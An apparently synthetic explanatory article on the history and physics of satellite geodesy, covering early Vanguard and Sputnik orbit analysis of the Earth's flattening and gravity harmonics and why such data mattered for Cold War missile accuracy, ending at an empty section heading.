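# Satellite geodesy, the shape of the Earth and missile targeting accuracy

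## The shape of the Earth and why long-range missiles depend on it

Geodesy is the measurement of the Earth's size, shape and gravity field, and of exact positions on it. For most of its history it served map-makers, navigators and philosophers who wanted to know how big the planet was. In the late 1950s geodesists began to use artificial satellites as instruments, because a satellite's orbit shifts with the unevenness of the Earth's gravity. At about the same time, the builders of intercontinental ballistic missiles began to need geodesy, because they had to hit a point thousands of kilometres away that nobody at the launch site could see. The scientists who tracked the first satellites published their results in open journals, and missile planners needed some of the same numbers. Satellite geodesy is therefore an example of a dual-use finding, a research result that serves both civilian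 and military or harmful purposes.

### Ellipsoid, geoid and datum

The Earth spins, and it bulges at the equator. To calculate with it, geodesists replace it with a reference ellipsoid, a smooth flattened sphere. A rubber ball under the light press of a hand has roughly the right form. Two numbers fix an ellipsoid completely: the equatorial radius, a, and the flattening, f, which is the difference between the equatorial and polar radii divided by the equatorial radius. With b for the polar radius,

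f = (a − b) / a

The Earth's equatorial radius, a, is about 6,378 kilometres and its flattening, f, is about 1/298, so the poles are some 21 kilometres nearer the centre than the equator is. On a classroom globe 30 centimetres wide, the same flattening would reduce the height by an unnoticeable one millimetre, but surveyors have to account for it in calculations that span a continent.

Even the direction of the flattening was once in dispute, according to the US Defense Mapping Agency's *Geodesy for the Layman* (1983). Newton and Huygens argued from theory that the Earth must be flatter at the poles. A degree of latitude would then be longer near the poles than near the equator, because the surface curves more gently there and a traveller has to go further before the stars shift by a degree. Cassini's survey of France found shorter degrees in the north, which would make the Earth egg-shaped.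 In 1735 the French Academy of Sciences sent an expedition to Peru to measure a degree near the equator, and it sent another to Lapland to measure one near the Arctic Circle. The measurements confirmed that the Earth is flatter at the poles. France had been too short a stretch to settle the question, given the errors in the survey.

The ellipsoid simplifies calculation, but mean sea level follows a different surface, the geoid, along which gravity potential is the same everywhere. If narrow canals were cut through every continent and left open to the sea at both ends, the still water in them would trace the geoid under the land. Because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, the geoid rises above and dips below the ellipsoid, by tens of metres in many places.

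A plumb line hangs at right angles to the geoid, so it is generally not perpendicular to the ellipsoid. The angle between the plumb line and the perpendicular to the ellipsoid is the deflection of the vertical. Near a mountain range, the plumb line leans slightly towards the mountains, and a levelled surface tilts relative to the ellipsoid by the same angle. Geodesists care about such small angles because one second of arc, 1/3,600 of a degree, corresponds to about 31 metres on the ground.

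A datum is a coordinate framework that fixes an ellipsoid to surveyed points. Suppose two neighbours each draw a plan of their own garden, measuring everything from their own back door. Both plans can be perfect, but neither neighbour can work out the distance from one's apple tree to the other's shed until somebody measures from door to door. Before the 1960s, each continent's maps had the same problem. The North American datum was measured from Meades Ranch in Kansas, the European one from Potsdam, and the Japanese one from Tokyo.

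Datums differed in more than their starting points. The simplest way to position the ellipsoid, which the Japanese surveyors followed, was to set it exactly perpendicular to the plumb line at the origin. This made the ellipsoid fit closely around the origin but moved its centre away from the Earth's, by an amount that depended on local variations in gravity. Tokyo sits on a steep slope of the geoid, so the misfit grew as the survey spread outwards. The ellipsoids themselves also differed. India used one from 1830 whose equatorial radius was 1.1 kilometres shorter than that of the 1924 ellipsoid common in Europe. According to the Defense Mapping Agency, nobody could accurately compute distance and direction between unconnected datums, however good each datum was on its own. Before the Second World War, neighbouring countries generally kept separate datums and saw a military advantage in doing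 so.

### Measuring the Earth before satellites

Star sights are the oldest way to fix a position. An observer measures the angle between the plumb line and a star, notes the exact time and looks the star up in a catalogue. In the northern hemisphere, the height of Polaris above the horizon is roughly the observer's latitude. The Earth turns one degree in about four minutes, so the delay between a star's crossing of the Greenwich meridian and its crossing of the local one gives the longitude. This method works on any island that a ship can reach, but the local deflection of the vertical tilts the plumb line and puts an error in every fix. The measured positions of two islands can therefore be wrong relative to each other by hundreds of metres, even if neither observer made a mistake.

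For anything better, surveyors relied on triangulation. They measured one side of a triangle with tapes or wires of invar, an alloy that hardly changes length with temperature. Then they measured the angles and calculated the other two sides by trigonometry. Each of those sides could serve as the base of a new triangle, so a chain of triangles could cross a continent. The best surveys had to be accurate to one part in 100,000, or ten metres in a thousand kilometres. The work was slow. One survey, by Friedrich Wilhelm von Struve and others, took some 40 years and ended north of the Arctic Circle in the 1850s, according to the philosopher of science Miguel Ohnesorge.

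Geodesists could calculate the shape of the geoid itself from gravity readings. A pendulum swings faster where gravity is stronger, and from the 1930s surveyors also had portable gravimeters, each essentially a weight on a very sensitive spring, which gave a reading in half an hour or less. In 1849 the British mathematician George Gabriel Stokes had published a formula that converts gravity readings into the height of the geoid, and in 1928 the Dutch geodesist F. A. Vening Meinesz produced the equivalent for the deflection of the vertical. Both formulas need readings from the entire globe, dense within about 500 miles of the point being calculated and sparser beyond. Most of the globe is sea, and a pendulum is useless on a rolling ship. In the 1920s Vening Meinesz solved this problem by taking a multiple-pendulum apparatus down in submarines, where the water is calmer. This was an advance,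 but, as the historian John Cloud notes in *Crossing the Olentangy River* (2000), only organisations with access to a submarine could use the method. Gravimeters for surface ships arrived in the 1950s and were not very accurate at first.

So the oceans remained the main gap in survey networks. Cloud stresses in *American Cartographic Transformations during the Cold War* (2002) that to extend a network, somebody had to stand on each new point, at least briefly. Triangulation also needs a line of sight from one point to the next. Surveyors could extend it across a strait, and they joined Norway to Denmark by dropping magnesium flares on parachutes and sighting on them from both shores at the same instant, but they could not extend it across the Atlantic. As a result, Miller writes in *How the U.S. Air Force Mapped the World* (2017), the exact distance from Paris to Rome was known, but the exact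 distance from Paris to New York was not.

Researchers tried several ways to measure distances across oceans. In May 1948 a team from Ohio State University, with military support, spread out along the path of a solar eclipse and timed the start and end of totality at each station. Because the Moon's shadow moves predictably, the time differences should have given the distances between stations, including one between Asia and the Aleutian Islands. The Air Force laboratory expected the data to be "most useful in the firing of long range guided missiles", according to a report quoted by Cloud. Eclipse methods never gave geodesists usable results, according to the Defense Mapping Agency.

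Hiran, a radio system that grew out of wartime equipment for blind bombing, did better. An aircraft flew between two ground stations and timed radio signals to each station and back, which gave the distance between the stations, up to about 500 miles. With more stations, surveyors could extend a net of triangles from island to island. The US Air Force used Hiran to tie North America to Europe across the North Atlantic. This only partly solved the problem, because errors accumulate along a chain of triangles and neither of the two datums it joined fitted the Earth as a whole.

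None of this helped with territory that Western surveyors could not enter. The United States got some of its geodetic data on the Soviet Union from other countries' surveys. Late in 1944 the Army sent the geodesist Floyd Hough to Europe with a small team to collect German maps and instruments. The 90 tons of material they shipped home included German and Russian geodetic surveys from the eastern front.

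### Aiming a ballistic missile

A ballistic missile flies in three stages. During powered flight, rocket engines lift the missile and bring it to the speed and direction it needs. This takes between one and five minutes, according to NTI's *Ballistic Missile Defense Challenge*. The engines then stop, and the warhead coasts through space under gravity alone. For an intercontinental shot, this unpowered stage is by far the longest. Finally, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and falls to the ground.

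After the first few minutes of flight, the warhead of an early intercontinental missile could not detect its target or correct its course. Where it landed depended on its position and velocity when the engines stopped, so someone had to calculate the right values before launch.

That calculation starts with the coordinates of the launch site and the target. Both must be on the same datum, or the range and bearing between them will be wrong. *Geodetic Control Gains Importance as Missile Accuracy Is Increased*, a secret article in the March 1959 *Air Intelligence Digest* that the CIA later released, compares a missile without such data to a pitcher with a superb fastball who cannot get it near the plate. It reports that in 1957 the US Air Force began putting the data for each shot into a pair of sheets, one for the launch site and one for the target.

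The planner also needs to know about gravity, which bends the missile's unpowered path. A flattened, lumpy Earth does not pull in quite the way a uniform sphere would. Gravity also affects inertial guidance during powered flight. The guidance system uses accelerometers, which measure forces on the missile, and gyroscopes, which keep the accelerometers pointing in known directions. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. Because an accelerometer's reading mixes the vehicle's own motion with the effect of gravity, the computer needs a model of the Earth's gravity field to separate them, and any error in the model carries into the computed velocity and position. On the ground, technicians set "down" by the local vertical. If they do not allow for the deflection of the vertical, the instrument starts with a slight tilt. The Defense Mapping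 Agency explains both effects for the inertial equipment that surveyors carry in vehicles, and the same physics applies in a missile.

Historians of missile accuracy have mostly written about the guidance instruments. Cloud complains that this leaves out half the problem, since a weapon that flies perfectly to a given point still fails if the target is somewhere else. The complaint seems fair, but it does not show how much errors in target location mattered at any given date, which depends on how accurate the missiles were.

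The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which planners expect half of its warheads to fall. A darts player with a CEP of five centimetres lands half the darts within five centimetres of the bullseye. But if the player throws in the dark, and the board hangs ten centimetres to the left of where the player believes it to be, a steadier arm will only produce a tighter cluster in the wrong place. Geodetic error has a similar effect on missiles. It is the part of a miss that comes from wrong positions or wrong gravity data rather than from faults in the missile. It hardly matters when a missile is very inaccurate, but it matters more as the missile improves.

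### Vanguard 1 and the expectations of 1957

The satellites came out of a civilian programme. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 was a worldwide campaign of Earth science, and its founders wanted nations to share their results openly, according to Mental Floss's *The Secret Cold War History of the Missile*. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised a satellite for it. The American project, Vanguard, belonged to the Naval Research Laboratory. After the Soviet Sputnik of October 1957 and two Vanguard launch failures, the team launched Vanguard 1 on 17 March 1958, and it is still in orbit. The satellite was an aluminium sphere 16 centimetres across, with a mass of about 1.5 kilograms. The flight summary in NASA's *Appendixes* gives an initial orbit between 406 and 2,465 miles up (roughly 650 to 3,970 kilometres), with one circuit every 134 minutes. The orbit was inclined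 at about 34 degrees to the equator. Ground stations tracked the satellite using its two small radio transmitters, which operated near 108 megahertz. The battery-powered one ran down in June 1958, but the solar-powered one lasted until May 1964, according to the spaceflight history site Drew Ex Machina.

The Vanguard team listed the shape of the Earth among the things their first satellites should determine, and scientists had been publishing proposals for satellite geodesy since 1956. W. H. Guier, who worked on satellite tracking at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, recalled in *Satellite Geodesy* in 1965 that, at the time of the first launches, people believed geodesists already knew the Earth's size, shape and gravity field well enough and that the motion of satellites would bring no surprises. He was writing after satellites had produced surprises, which may have made the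 earlier confidence look more uniform than it was. Still, the belief was reasonable in 1957. After two centuries of surveys, the ellipsoids in use around the world had flattenings between about 1/293 and 1/301, and only the last digit or two seemed uncertain.

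## How a satellite's orbit reveals the Earth's gravity field

A satellite orbiting a uniform sphere with no air would follow the same ellipse forever. The Earth's equatorial bulge changes the pull of gravity by only about one part in a thousand, and every other broad irregularity changes it by a few parts in a million or less. A real orbit is therefore very nearly an ellipse, but the ellipse slowly turns and slightly changes shape. Geodesists measure these changes and use them to calculate the Earth's gravity field.

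Slow drifts in a satellite's orbit are generally more practical to measure than the acceleration that gravity produces from moment to moment. Cook (1963), in *The Contribution of Observations of Satellites to the Determination of the Earth's Gravitational Potential*, explains that measuring the acceleration was generally impractical because the pull of a spherical Earth swamps the small differences, air resistance adds irregular accelerations, and the method needs a network of observatories whose positions are already accurately known. Slow drifts avoid most of these problems because they build up over time. Similarly, a watch that gains one second a day seems accurate over an afternoon but is noticeably fast after three months, when the error has reached a minute and a half.

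### Gravity as a sum of harmonics

A musician can describe the sound of a string as a fundamental note plus overtones of different strengths. Geodesists describe the Earth's gravity in much the same way. They start from the gravity potential V, a number attached to each point in space, whose steepness at that point gives the strength of the pull. Then they write V as the potential of a sphere plus a series of corrections, called harmonics:

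V = (GM / r) × [1 − J2 (R/r)² P2 − J3 (R/r)³ P3 − … − longitude terms]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass, r the distance from its centre and R its equatorial radius. P2 and P3 are fixed mathematical functions of the latitude φ, the same for every planet:

P2 = (3 sin²φ − 1) / 2

P3 = (5 sin³φ − 3 sin φ) / 2

Only the numbers J2, J3 and so on are specific to the Earth, and the geodesist wants to find them. These numbers, called the zonal harmonics, describe how gravity varies with latitude.

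J2 describes the equatorial bulge. P2 equals 1 at both poles and −1/2 along the equator, so a positive J2 raises sea level at the equator and lowers it equally at the two poles. J3 describes a difference between the hemispheres, because P3 is 1 at the North Pole, −1 at the South Pole and zero at the equator. The Earth's J3 is negative, so it raises sea level slightly at the North Pole and in southern middle latitudes, and lowers it at the South Pole and in northern middle latitudes. With the heights greatly exaggerated, the result looks like a pear with its stem at the North Pole. The series has no J1 term because r is measured from the Earth's centre of mass, the point that a satellite orbits.

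The longitude terms describe differences between places at the same latitude. The simplest makes the equator slightly elliptical, with two bulges on opposite sides of the globe and two hollows between them. Most of the others form a chequerboard of highs and lows, and geodesists call these tesseral harmonics, from the Latin for a tile.

A satellite's height matters because the factors (R/r)², (R/r)³ and so on shrink as r increases. At Vanguard 1's average distance from the Earth's centre, the J2 correction has dropped to about 54 per cent of its strength at the surface, and the tenth-degree correction, J10, to less than 5 per cent. Satellites therefore detect the broad features of the field but miss the fine ones.

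### Why even terms produce drifts and odd terms produce swings

Two points locate the ellipse. The node is where the orbit crosses the equator going north, and perigee is where it comes closest to the Earth. The inclination, i, is the angle between the orbit and the equator. The eccentricity, e, gives the shape of the ellipse and is zero for a circle. The semi-major axis, a, is half the ellipse's length.

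The bulge moves the node. While the satellite is north of the equator, the extra mass around the Earth's waist pulls it slightly south, so it returns to the equator a little sooner than it otherwise would. South of the equator the bulge pulls it north, and again it crosses early. For a satellite travelling eastwards, each crossing therefore falls slightly to the west of where it would have been, and the whole plane of the orbit turns westwards. With n for the satellite's average motion in degrees per day, and p for a(1 − e²), the rate is

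node drift = −(3/2) n J2 (R/p)² cos i

Perigee moves too. For an orbit near the equator, the bulge's extra pull bends the path most sharply at low altitude, and the satellite travels a little more than 360 degrees from one lowest point to the next. The rate is

perigee drift = (3/4) n J2 (R/p)² (4 − 5 sin²i)

The expression in the last bracket falls to zero at an inclination of 63.4 degrees. At that inclination perigee barely moves, and in steeper orbits it moves backwards.

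These formulas are good first approximations. Kaula (1963), in *Improved Geodetic Results from Camera Observations of Satellites*, lists the size, shape and daily motion of several orbits fitted to photographs. The table below applies the two formulas to three of these orbits. Drifts are in degrees per day, and a minus sign means that the node moves westward or perigee moves backward.

| Satellite | Inclination | Node drift, formula | Node drift, fitted orbit | Perigee drift, formula | Perigee drift, fitted orbit |
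|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard 2 | 32.9° | −3.49 | −3.50 | +5.25 | +5.26 |
| Vanguard 3 | 33.4° | −3.26 | −3.27 | +4.86 | +4.87 |
| A high satellite of 1961 | 95.9° | +0.21 | +0.21 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

The 1961 satellite had a slightly retrograde orbit, so cos i is negative and the node drifts east. The small discrepancies come from terms that the formulas leave out.

J4, J6 and the other even terms also produce steady drifts, though much weaker ones. Odd terms do not, and Cook explains why. The rate at which the node moves depends on the sideways force on the satellite multiplied by a quantity that is positive north of the equator and negative south of it. An even term is symmetrical about the equator, so its sideways force also changes sign there. The product therefore has the same sign in both hemispheres, and the effect accumulates with each orbit. With an odd term, the product has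 opposite signs in the two hemispheres, so the effects from the two halves of the orbit oppose each other.

The effects of the odd terms do not quite cancel on an elliptical orbit, because the satellite is closer to the Earth in one hemisphere than in the other. The remainder depends on where perigee lies, so it reverses as perigee moves round the orbit and completes a cycle when perigee returns to its starting place. Steady drift therefore reveals the even terms, and a slow oscillation with the same period as perigee's motion reveals the odd ones.

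The oscillation is easiest to see in the eccentricity. With ω for the angle from the node to perigee and e₀ for the average eccentricity,

e = e₀ − (1/2) (J3/J2) (R/a) sin i sin ω

J2 appears in the formula about J3 because it determines how fast perigee moves. The slower perigee moves, the longer J3 raises or lowers the eccentricity before the effect reverses.

### Vanguard 1 in numbers

With heights of about 650 and 3,970 kilometres at its lowest and highest points, Vanguard 1 had a semi-major axis of about 8,690 kilometres and an eccentricity of 0.19. A lap of 134.2 minutes gives 10.7 laps a day, so n is about 3,863 degrees per day. The inclination was 34.25 degrees. From these figures p is about 8,376 kilometres and (R/p)² about 0.580. J2 is about 0.0010826. Then

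node drift = −1.5 × 3,863 × 0.0010826 × 0.580 × 0.827 = −3.0 degrees per day

That moves the equator crossing about 335 kilometres west every day, measured against the stars, and takes the node all the way round in 120 days. If J2 were one per cent larger, the node would be a further three degrees west after 100 days, or about 335 kilometres, which anyone tracking the satellite would have noticed.

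For perigee the bracket 4 − 5 sin²i comes to 2.42, and

perigee drift = 0.75 × 3,863 × 0.0010826 × 0.580 × 2.42 = 4.4 degrees per day

so perigee needs about 82 days for a full circuit. The eccentricity should rise and fall over the same period. J3 is about −2.4 millionths, which makes the size of the swing on either side of the average

0.5 × (2.4 / 1,083) × (6,378 / 8,690) × 0.563 = 0.00046

Multiplying this by the semi-major axis gives 4 kilometres. In each cycle, perigee should therefore rise from about 4 kilometres below its average height to about 4 kilometres above it over some 41 days.

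John O'Keefe, Ann Eckels and R. K. Squires found this swing and described it in a short paper of February 1959, which NASA's *Satellite Geodesy 1958-1964* (1966) reprints. They report that the eccentricity oscillated with an amplitude of 0.00042 ± 0.00003 and a period of 80 days, and was greatest when perigee was in the northern hemisphere. That amplitude corresponds to 3.6 or 3.7 kilometres of perigee height.

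In his 1965 article, Guier puts the typical swing in perigee height at several tens of miles, but his own formula for the eccentricity, used above, gives only a few miles. When the change in eccentricity is multiplied by a to get a height, a cancels out and leaves (1/2)(J3/J2) R sin i, which is about 7 kilometres times sin i. That is 4 kilometres for Vanguard 1 and at most 7 for an orbit over the poles, however large the orbit. The remaining odd terms are weaker and could add much more only near an inclination of 63.4 degrees, where perigee hardly moves and a small effect can build up for years. O'Keefe's measurement also supports the smaller figure.

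O'Keefe and colleagues identified J3 as the cause by eliminating the alternatives. An even term could not produce an effect whose sign depended on which hemisphere perigee was in. Longitude terms could not produce it either, since their pattern is the same in both hemispheres apart from a shift in longitude. That left the odd zonal terms. J1 does not exist, and the higher ones fade with distance, so most of the effect had to come from J3, though they allowed that J5 might contribute.

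### Air, sunlight, the Sun and the Moon

Other forces also act on a satellite, and the geodesist has to remove their effects before attributing changes in the orbit to the Earth's gravity field. Air drag is the largest. It acts almost exactly backwards along the satellite's path, so it hardly disturbs the plane of the orbit, and a geodesist interested only in the node can largely ignore it. Drag does make the orbit smaller and rounder. It acts mainly near perigee, where the air is densest, and slows the satellite so that it rises less high on the other side of the orbit, while perigee itself stays almost where it was.

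Drag seriously complicates the measurement of J3 because it also changes the eccentricity, and does so irregularly as the upper atmosphere swells and thins with solar activity. Cook describes how O'Keefe's group corrected for this. A smaller orbit has a shorter period, so they used the change in period to calculate how much the orbit had shrunk. They then assumed that perigee height had stayed constant, calculated how much rounder drag had made the orbit, and subtracted that change from the observed eccentricity. Kaula later took the simpler precaution of discarding observations from days when a magnetic index showed that the upper atmosphere was badly disturbed.

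Vanguard 1 needed little correction for drag. Even at perigee it was 650 kilometres up, where there is very little air, and it was small and solid, with a cross-section of only about 0.13 square centimetres per gram, compared with 15.9 for a balloon satellite that Kaula used. On the Russian satellites, according to Cook, drag hid the slow swings in eccentricity altogether. Sputnik 2's inclination of about 65 degrees was a further disadvantage, because it was so close to the angle at which perigee stands still that one circuit of perigee would have taken more than two years. The satellite stayed up for only about six months, as Vetter notes in *The Evolution of Earth Gravitational Models Used in Astrodynamics*.

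The Moon and the Sun also pull on the satellite and slowly shift the node and perigee of its orbit, the Sun about half as strongly as the Moon. These effects grow with height, but astronomers can calculate them because they know where the Sun and Moon are. Sunlight also exerts a small pressure, which matters mainly for high satellites that are large and light. The correction for relativity is negligible. Cook puts it at about 0.005 degrees a year in the motion of perigee, whereas J2 moves Vanguard 1's perigee by more than four degrees a day.

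Drag is weaker in a higher orbit, but so is the effect of the gravity field's harmonics, and the pull of the Sun and Moon matters more. Kaula later worked with a satellite so high that its orbit gave him no useful information about harmonics above the fourth degree.

### Why one orbit is not enough

Suppose a shopper buys two apples and three pears every week and records only the total price. The shopper can't work out the price of an apple from these totals, however many there are, without buying a different mix in some weeks.

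Geodesists face the same difficulty with the even harmonics. The observed node drift of one satellite gives them one equation,

k2 J2 + k4 J4 + k6 J6 + … = observed drift

where theory supplies k2, k4 and k6 from the size, shape and above all the inclination of the orbit. Two satellites with the same inclination produce almost the same equation twice. Sputnik 2 at 65 degrees and Vanguard 1 at 34 were different enough to separate J2 from J4, and Explorer 4, launched later in 1958 at 50 degrees, brought in J6. Vanguard 1 could also yield J2 and J4 by itself, because the node and perigee respond to the two terms in different proportions.

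For several years most satellites orbited in three narrow bands around these same inclinations. Cook explains that launch safety and the location of the range instruments determined the orbits, so geodesists had to use whatever was available. By 1963 Desmond King-Hele, who had studied the orbits of the first Sputniks from England, and two colleagues had data from seven satellites with inclinations from 28 to 97 degrees.

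The inclination must also be accurate, because cos i appears in the formula for the node's drift. For Vanguard 1, an error of a hundredth of a degree changes the calculated J2 by about one part in 8,000. Cook warns that errors in the inclination can account for almost all the uncertainty in J2, because the node's drift is so easy to measure accurately.

The error estimates that scientists published with their results in these years deserve some suspicion. Each solution included only a limited number of terms, for example up to J6, and the effects of the omitted terms distorted the values of the others. One Soviet analyst got values of J2 between 1,080.6 and 1,084.1 millionths depending on which data he used. Cook compared several published solutions by dividing each one's distance from the average by its stated error, squaring the results and adding them up. With realistic errors, the total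 for J2 should have been about 3. It was 60, and almost all of it came from the solution by Yoshihide Kozai of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, who had used perigee as well as the node. Cook concluded that there was a systematic error in either the theory or the data for perigee, but could not tell which. The disagreement affected only the last digits and did not put the size of the bulge itself in doubt.

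### Three ways to track a satellite

The accuracy of an orbit depends on the observations used to calculate it, but a drift that builds up over months can be measured well even from a few rough observations. Emil Buchar in Prague calculated the drift of Sputnik 2's node from just 33 visual sightings, made in Czechoslovakia between December 1957 and March 1958. His result, which NASA reprinted, was 2.9007 degrees a day, with an error of 0.0046. The J2 formula gives 2.90.

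Minitrack, the radio network built for Vanguard, measured the satellite's direction from each station using pairs of antennas spaced apart on the ground. The satellite's signal usually reached one antenna slightly before the other, and the delay gave the angle. For antennas 100 metres apart, a change of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) alters the path difference by about 3 centimetres, roughly a hundredth of Vanguard's radio wavelength. The method worked through cloud and in daylight, but only while the satellite's transmitter was working.

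Baker-Nunn cameras, which the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory placed at twelve sites around the world, also measured directions, but against the stars. A motor moved the camera to follow the satellite, so even a faint satellite left a sharp image, while the stars left short trails. A shutter interrupted the trails at precisely known times, and a star catalogue then gave the satellite's position in the sky. The timing had to be precise because a satellite in a low orbit covers about 8 metres in a thousandth of a second, so a clock error of two thousandths of a second causes as much error as measuring the photograph does. The satellite needed no transmitter, but it had to be in sunlight while the sky at the camera was dark and clear, which mostly limited observations to an hour or two around dawn and dusk.

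Doppler tracking measures a satellite's speed along the line of sight. Its radio signal shifts in frequency just as an ambulance siren sounds higher when approaching and lower when driving away. The satellite is closest when the received frequency matches the frequency it transmitted. How quickly the frequency drops gives the distance, because a nearby satellite switches from approaching to receding much faster than a distant one. Guier describes how his laboratory reduced the 200 to 400 readings from each pass to two numbers, the satellite's error along its track and its error in distance from the station. The satellites transmitted on two frequencies so the receivers could cancel most of the delay caused by the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere.

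| System | What it measures | Precision | Equivalent error in position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitrack | Direction of a radio signal | 1–2 minutes of arc | 300–600 m at a distance of 1,000 km |
| Baker-Nunn camera | Direction against the stars | 2–5 seconds of arc | 10–25 m at a distance of 1,000 km |
| Doppler | Speed towards or away from the station | About 6–14 cm per second | 10–20 m for a whole pass |

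The Minitrack figure is somewhat uncertain. Vetter gives 20 seconds of arc in his text but one to two minutes in his table of instruments. Cook, writing while the network was in use, gives about two minutes for the data that geodesists were analysing, so the larger figure is probably closer to the accuracy they had to work with. The Doppler figure measures how well neighbouring stations agreed. Guier thought the true error was between 10 and 30 metres, mostly because the atmosphere bends and slows radio waves.

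Even Minitrack was accurate enough to measure J3. A shift of 4 kilometres seen from 1,000 kilometres away is about 14 minutes of arc, which is several times the error of a single observation. The Vanguard team also had months of observations to average.

### Why longitude terms need the whole world

Observing for longer does not help with the longitude terms, because the Earth turns underneath the orbit. A region of stronger gravity that pulls the satellite forward now will pull it back within hours, before the satellite has moved far off its path. Guier puts the resulting wobbles at a few tenths of a mile, or some hundreds of metres, with periods of a day or less.

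To follow a wobble that lasts half a day, observers need precise fixes on almost every orbit, from stations spread around the globe. Minitrack's errors were about as large as the wobble itself. Kaula nevertheless tried to measure it from 385 days of Vanguard 1 data, but Cook judged that most of the resulting coefficients were not statistically significant. By the end of 1964 the US Navy's Doppler network was supplying more than a hundred sets of data per satellite per day.

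If a tracking station is 200 metres east of its position on the map, every satellite it observes will seem to be 200 metres out of place. This error repeats once a day as the Earth turns, just as the effect of a longitude term does, so geodesists had to solve for the stations' positions and the gravity field together. Kaula, in *Variations of the Earth's Gravitational Field from Camera Tracking of Satellites*, did this with 7,234 photographic observations of five satellites. He solved simultaneously for 44 longitude coefficients, 36 station coordinates (three for each of the twelve cameras) and 511 numbers describing the orbits. As with the even harmonics, he needed several orbits to separate the terms, because different longitude terms can produce wobbles of exactly the same period.

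The pushes from these lumps usually cancel, but they add up if a satellite completes a whole number of laps while the Earth turns once beneath its orbit, because it then meets the same lumps at the same points every day. Vanguard 3 made almost exactly eleven laps a day. In *11th Order Resonance Terms in the Geopotential from the Orbit of Vanguard 3*, Wagner (1973) traced slow changes of up to 0.0002 in its eccentricity and 0.02 degrees in its inclination over three and a half years to terms in the gravity field that repeat eleven times around the globe. The effects of these terms are normally almost undetectable at that height. Because several such terms act together, one resonant orbit determines only a combination of them.

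Guier argued that cameras could not be used to determine the gravity field at all. Their observations bunch around dawn and dusk, so the gaps recur at the same times each day, which is the worst possible pattern for measuring an effect that varies daily. He worked on the Doppler system and had a stake in the answer, but the weakness was real. Kaula, who worked with camera observations, wrote in *Determination of the Earth's Gravitational Field* that theory and instruments were already more than accurate enough for the broad features of the field, and that every method, including gravity surveys on the ground, suffered from poorly distributed observations.

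Yet camera tracking worked better than Guier's argument suggests. Kaula strengthened his large photographic solution with a few other kinds of data, such as the slow drift of satellites that hover near one longitude, and compared the result with earlier independent solutions. The closest match was Richard Anderle's, derived from Doppler tracking. Over the 38 coefficients compared, the geoid heights from the two solutions differed by about 7 metres on average.

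## What Vanguard 1 and other early satellites showed

The flattening was the first number to change. In 1957 the standard value in Western geodesy was 1/297, from the International ellipsoid of 1924, which corresponds to a J2 of about 1,092 millionths. The true flattening is about 1/298.26, and the true J2 is about 1,082.6 millionths. The 1924 ellipsoid puts the poles 21,476 metres nearer the Earth's centre than the equator. The correct figure is 21,385 metres, so the ellipsoid's equatorial bulge was about 91 metres too large.

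### Who corrected the flattening

The Czech astronomer Emil Buchar's 1958 paper in *Nature*, which NASA reprinted, was among the earliest attempts. His 33 sightings from Czechoslovakia gave him the drift of the node of the Soviet satellite Sputnik 2, but he also needed the size, shape and inclination of its orbit. He took the inclination and eccentricity from Desmond King-Hele in England, and later added figures from the circulars of the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in the United States. All of these data were public.

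Buchar's first estimate was 1/297.7 ± 0.3. After he added four more values for the size and shape of the orbit, it became 1/297.4 ± 0.2. The extra data made the result worse. The second figure differs from the modern value by more than four times its stated error and does not clearly rule out the old 1/297.

He put the uncertainty in his first J2 at 2.4 millionths. Errors in the drift of the node contributed about 1.7 millionths, the inclination 1.2 and the size of the orbit 1.0. These add up to more than 2.4 because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. He could also make only a rough allowance for J4.

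King-Hele and R. H. Merson, at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, also worked on Sputnik 2. Cook credits them and Buchar with showing definitely that the satellite's node moved more slowly than surface gravity measurements predicted. Data from one satellite could not separate J2 from J4, so in 1958 Cook also used gravity surveys and arrived at a J2 of about 1,083 millionths, which corresponds to a flattening of 1/298.2.

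Vanguard 1 made the gravity surveys unnecessary. Luigi Jacchia of the Smithsonian observatory and King-Hele each combined the motion of its node with that of Sputnik 2's and got J2 and J4 from satellites alone. In 1959 King-Hele and Merson added Explorer 4 and published a J2 of 1,083.0 ± 0.2 millionths. That year John O'Keefe, Ann Eckels and R. K. Squires got 1,082.5 ± 0.1 millionths from the motion of Vanguard 1's node and perigee, without using any other satellite. The two methods had little in common, but their results differed by less than one part in 2,000.

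The solutions that Cook describes do not include Explorer 1, the first American satellite. Its inclination of about 33 degrees was nearly the same as Vanguard 1's, and its perigee was much lower, so drag disturbed its orbit more.

Later accounts divide the credit along national lines. NASA's volume dates the start of space geodesy to the 1958 analysis of Vanguard 1. Guier credits the finding of a smaller bulge to a paper by O'Keefe that he dates to 1958, though the journal volume he cites is from 1959. Cook, who worked in England, starts with the Sputnik observers. Groups in Prague, England and the United States all published within the same year, so none had much of a lead. Judged by content, the Sputnik 2 observers found the discrepancy, and combining their data with Vanguard 1's turned it into an independent measurement. Buchar's method was sound, but his result was not accurate enough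 to settle the matter.

Cook estimated that within two years of the first launch, geodesists knew the Earth's flattening about twenty times more accurately than surface gravity measurements allowed.

### The Krasovsky ellipsoid

Soviet surveyors already had the right flattening, 1/298.3, in the ellipsoid that Feodosy Krasovsky completed in 1940. Its poles are 21,382 metres nearer the centre than its equator, only about 3 metres from the modern figure. Its equatorial radius of 6,378,245 metres is 108 metres too large, compared with 251 metres for the 1924 ellipsoid. American geodesists were still using a flattening of 1/297 in 1956, for the ellipsoid named after Floyd Hough, who had collected the German survey records during the war.

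Krasovsky chose his value for the flattening well, but he probably had some luck, because he could not have been as sure of it as its accuracy suggests. Surveyors of his time relied mainly on the curvature of long arcs on the ground. O'Keefe explains in *The Earth-Moon System in the Light of Recent Discoveries in Space Science* that such arcs fix only a relation between the radius and the flattening, so a geodesist who assumes a different flattening will find a different radius that fits the arcs nearly as well.

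The satellite papers of 1958 and 1959 therefore corrected the ellipsoid that was standard in Washington and Paris by 91 metres, but confirmed the value already on Soviet maps. Part of that confirmation came from a Soviet satellite that anyone beneath its path could watch.

### The pear-shaped term

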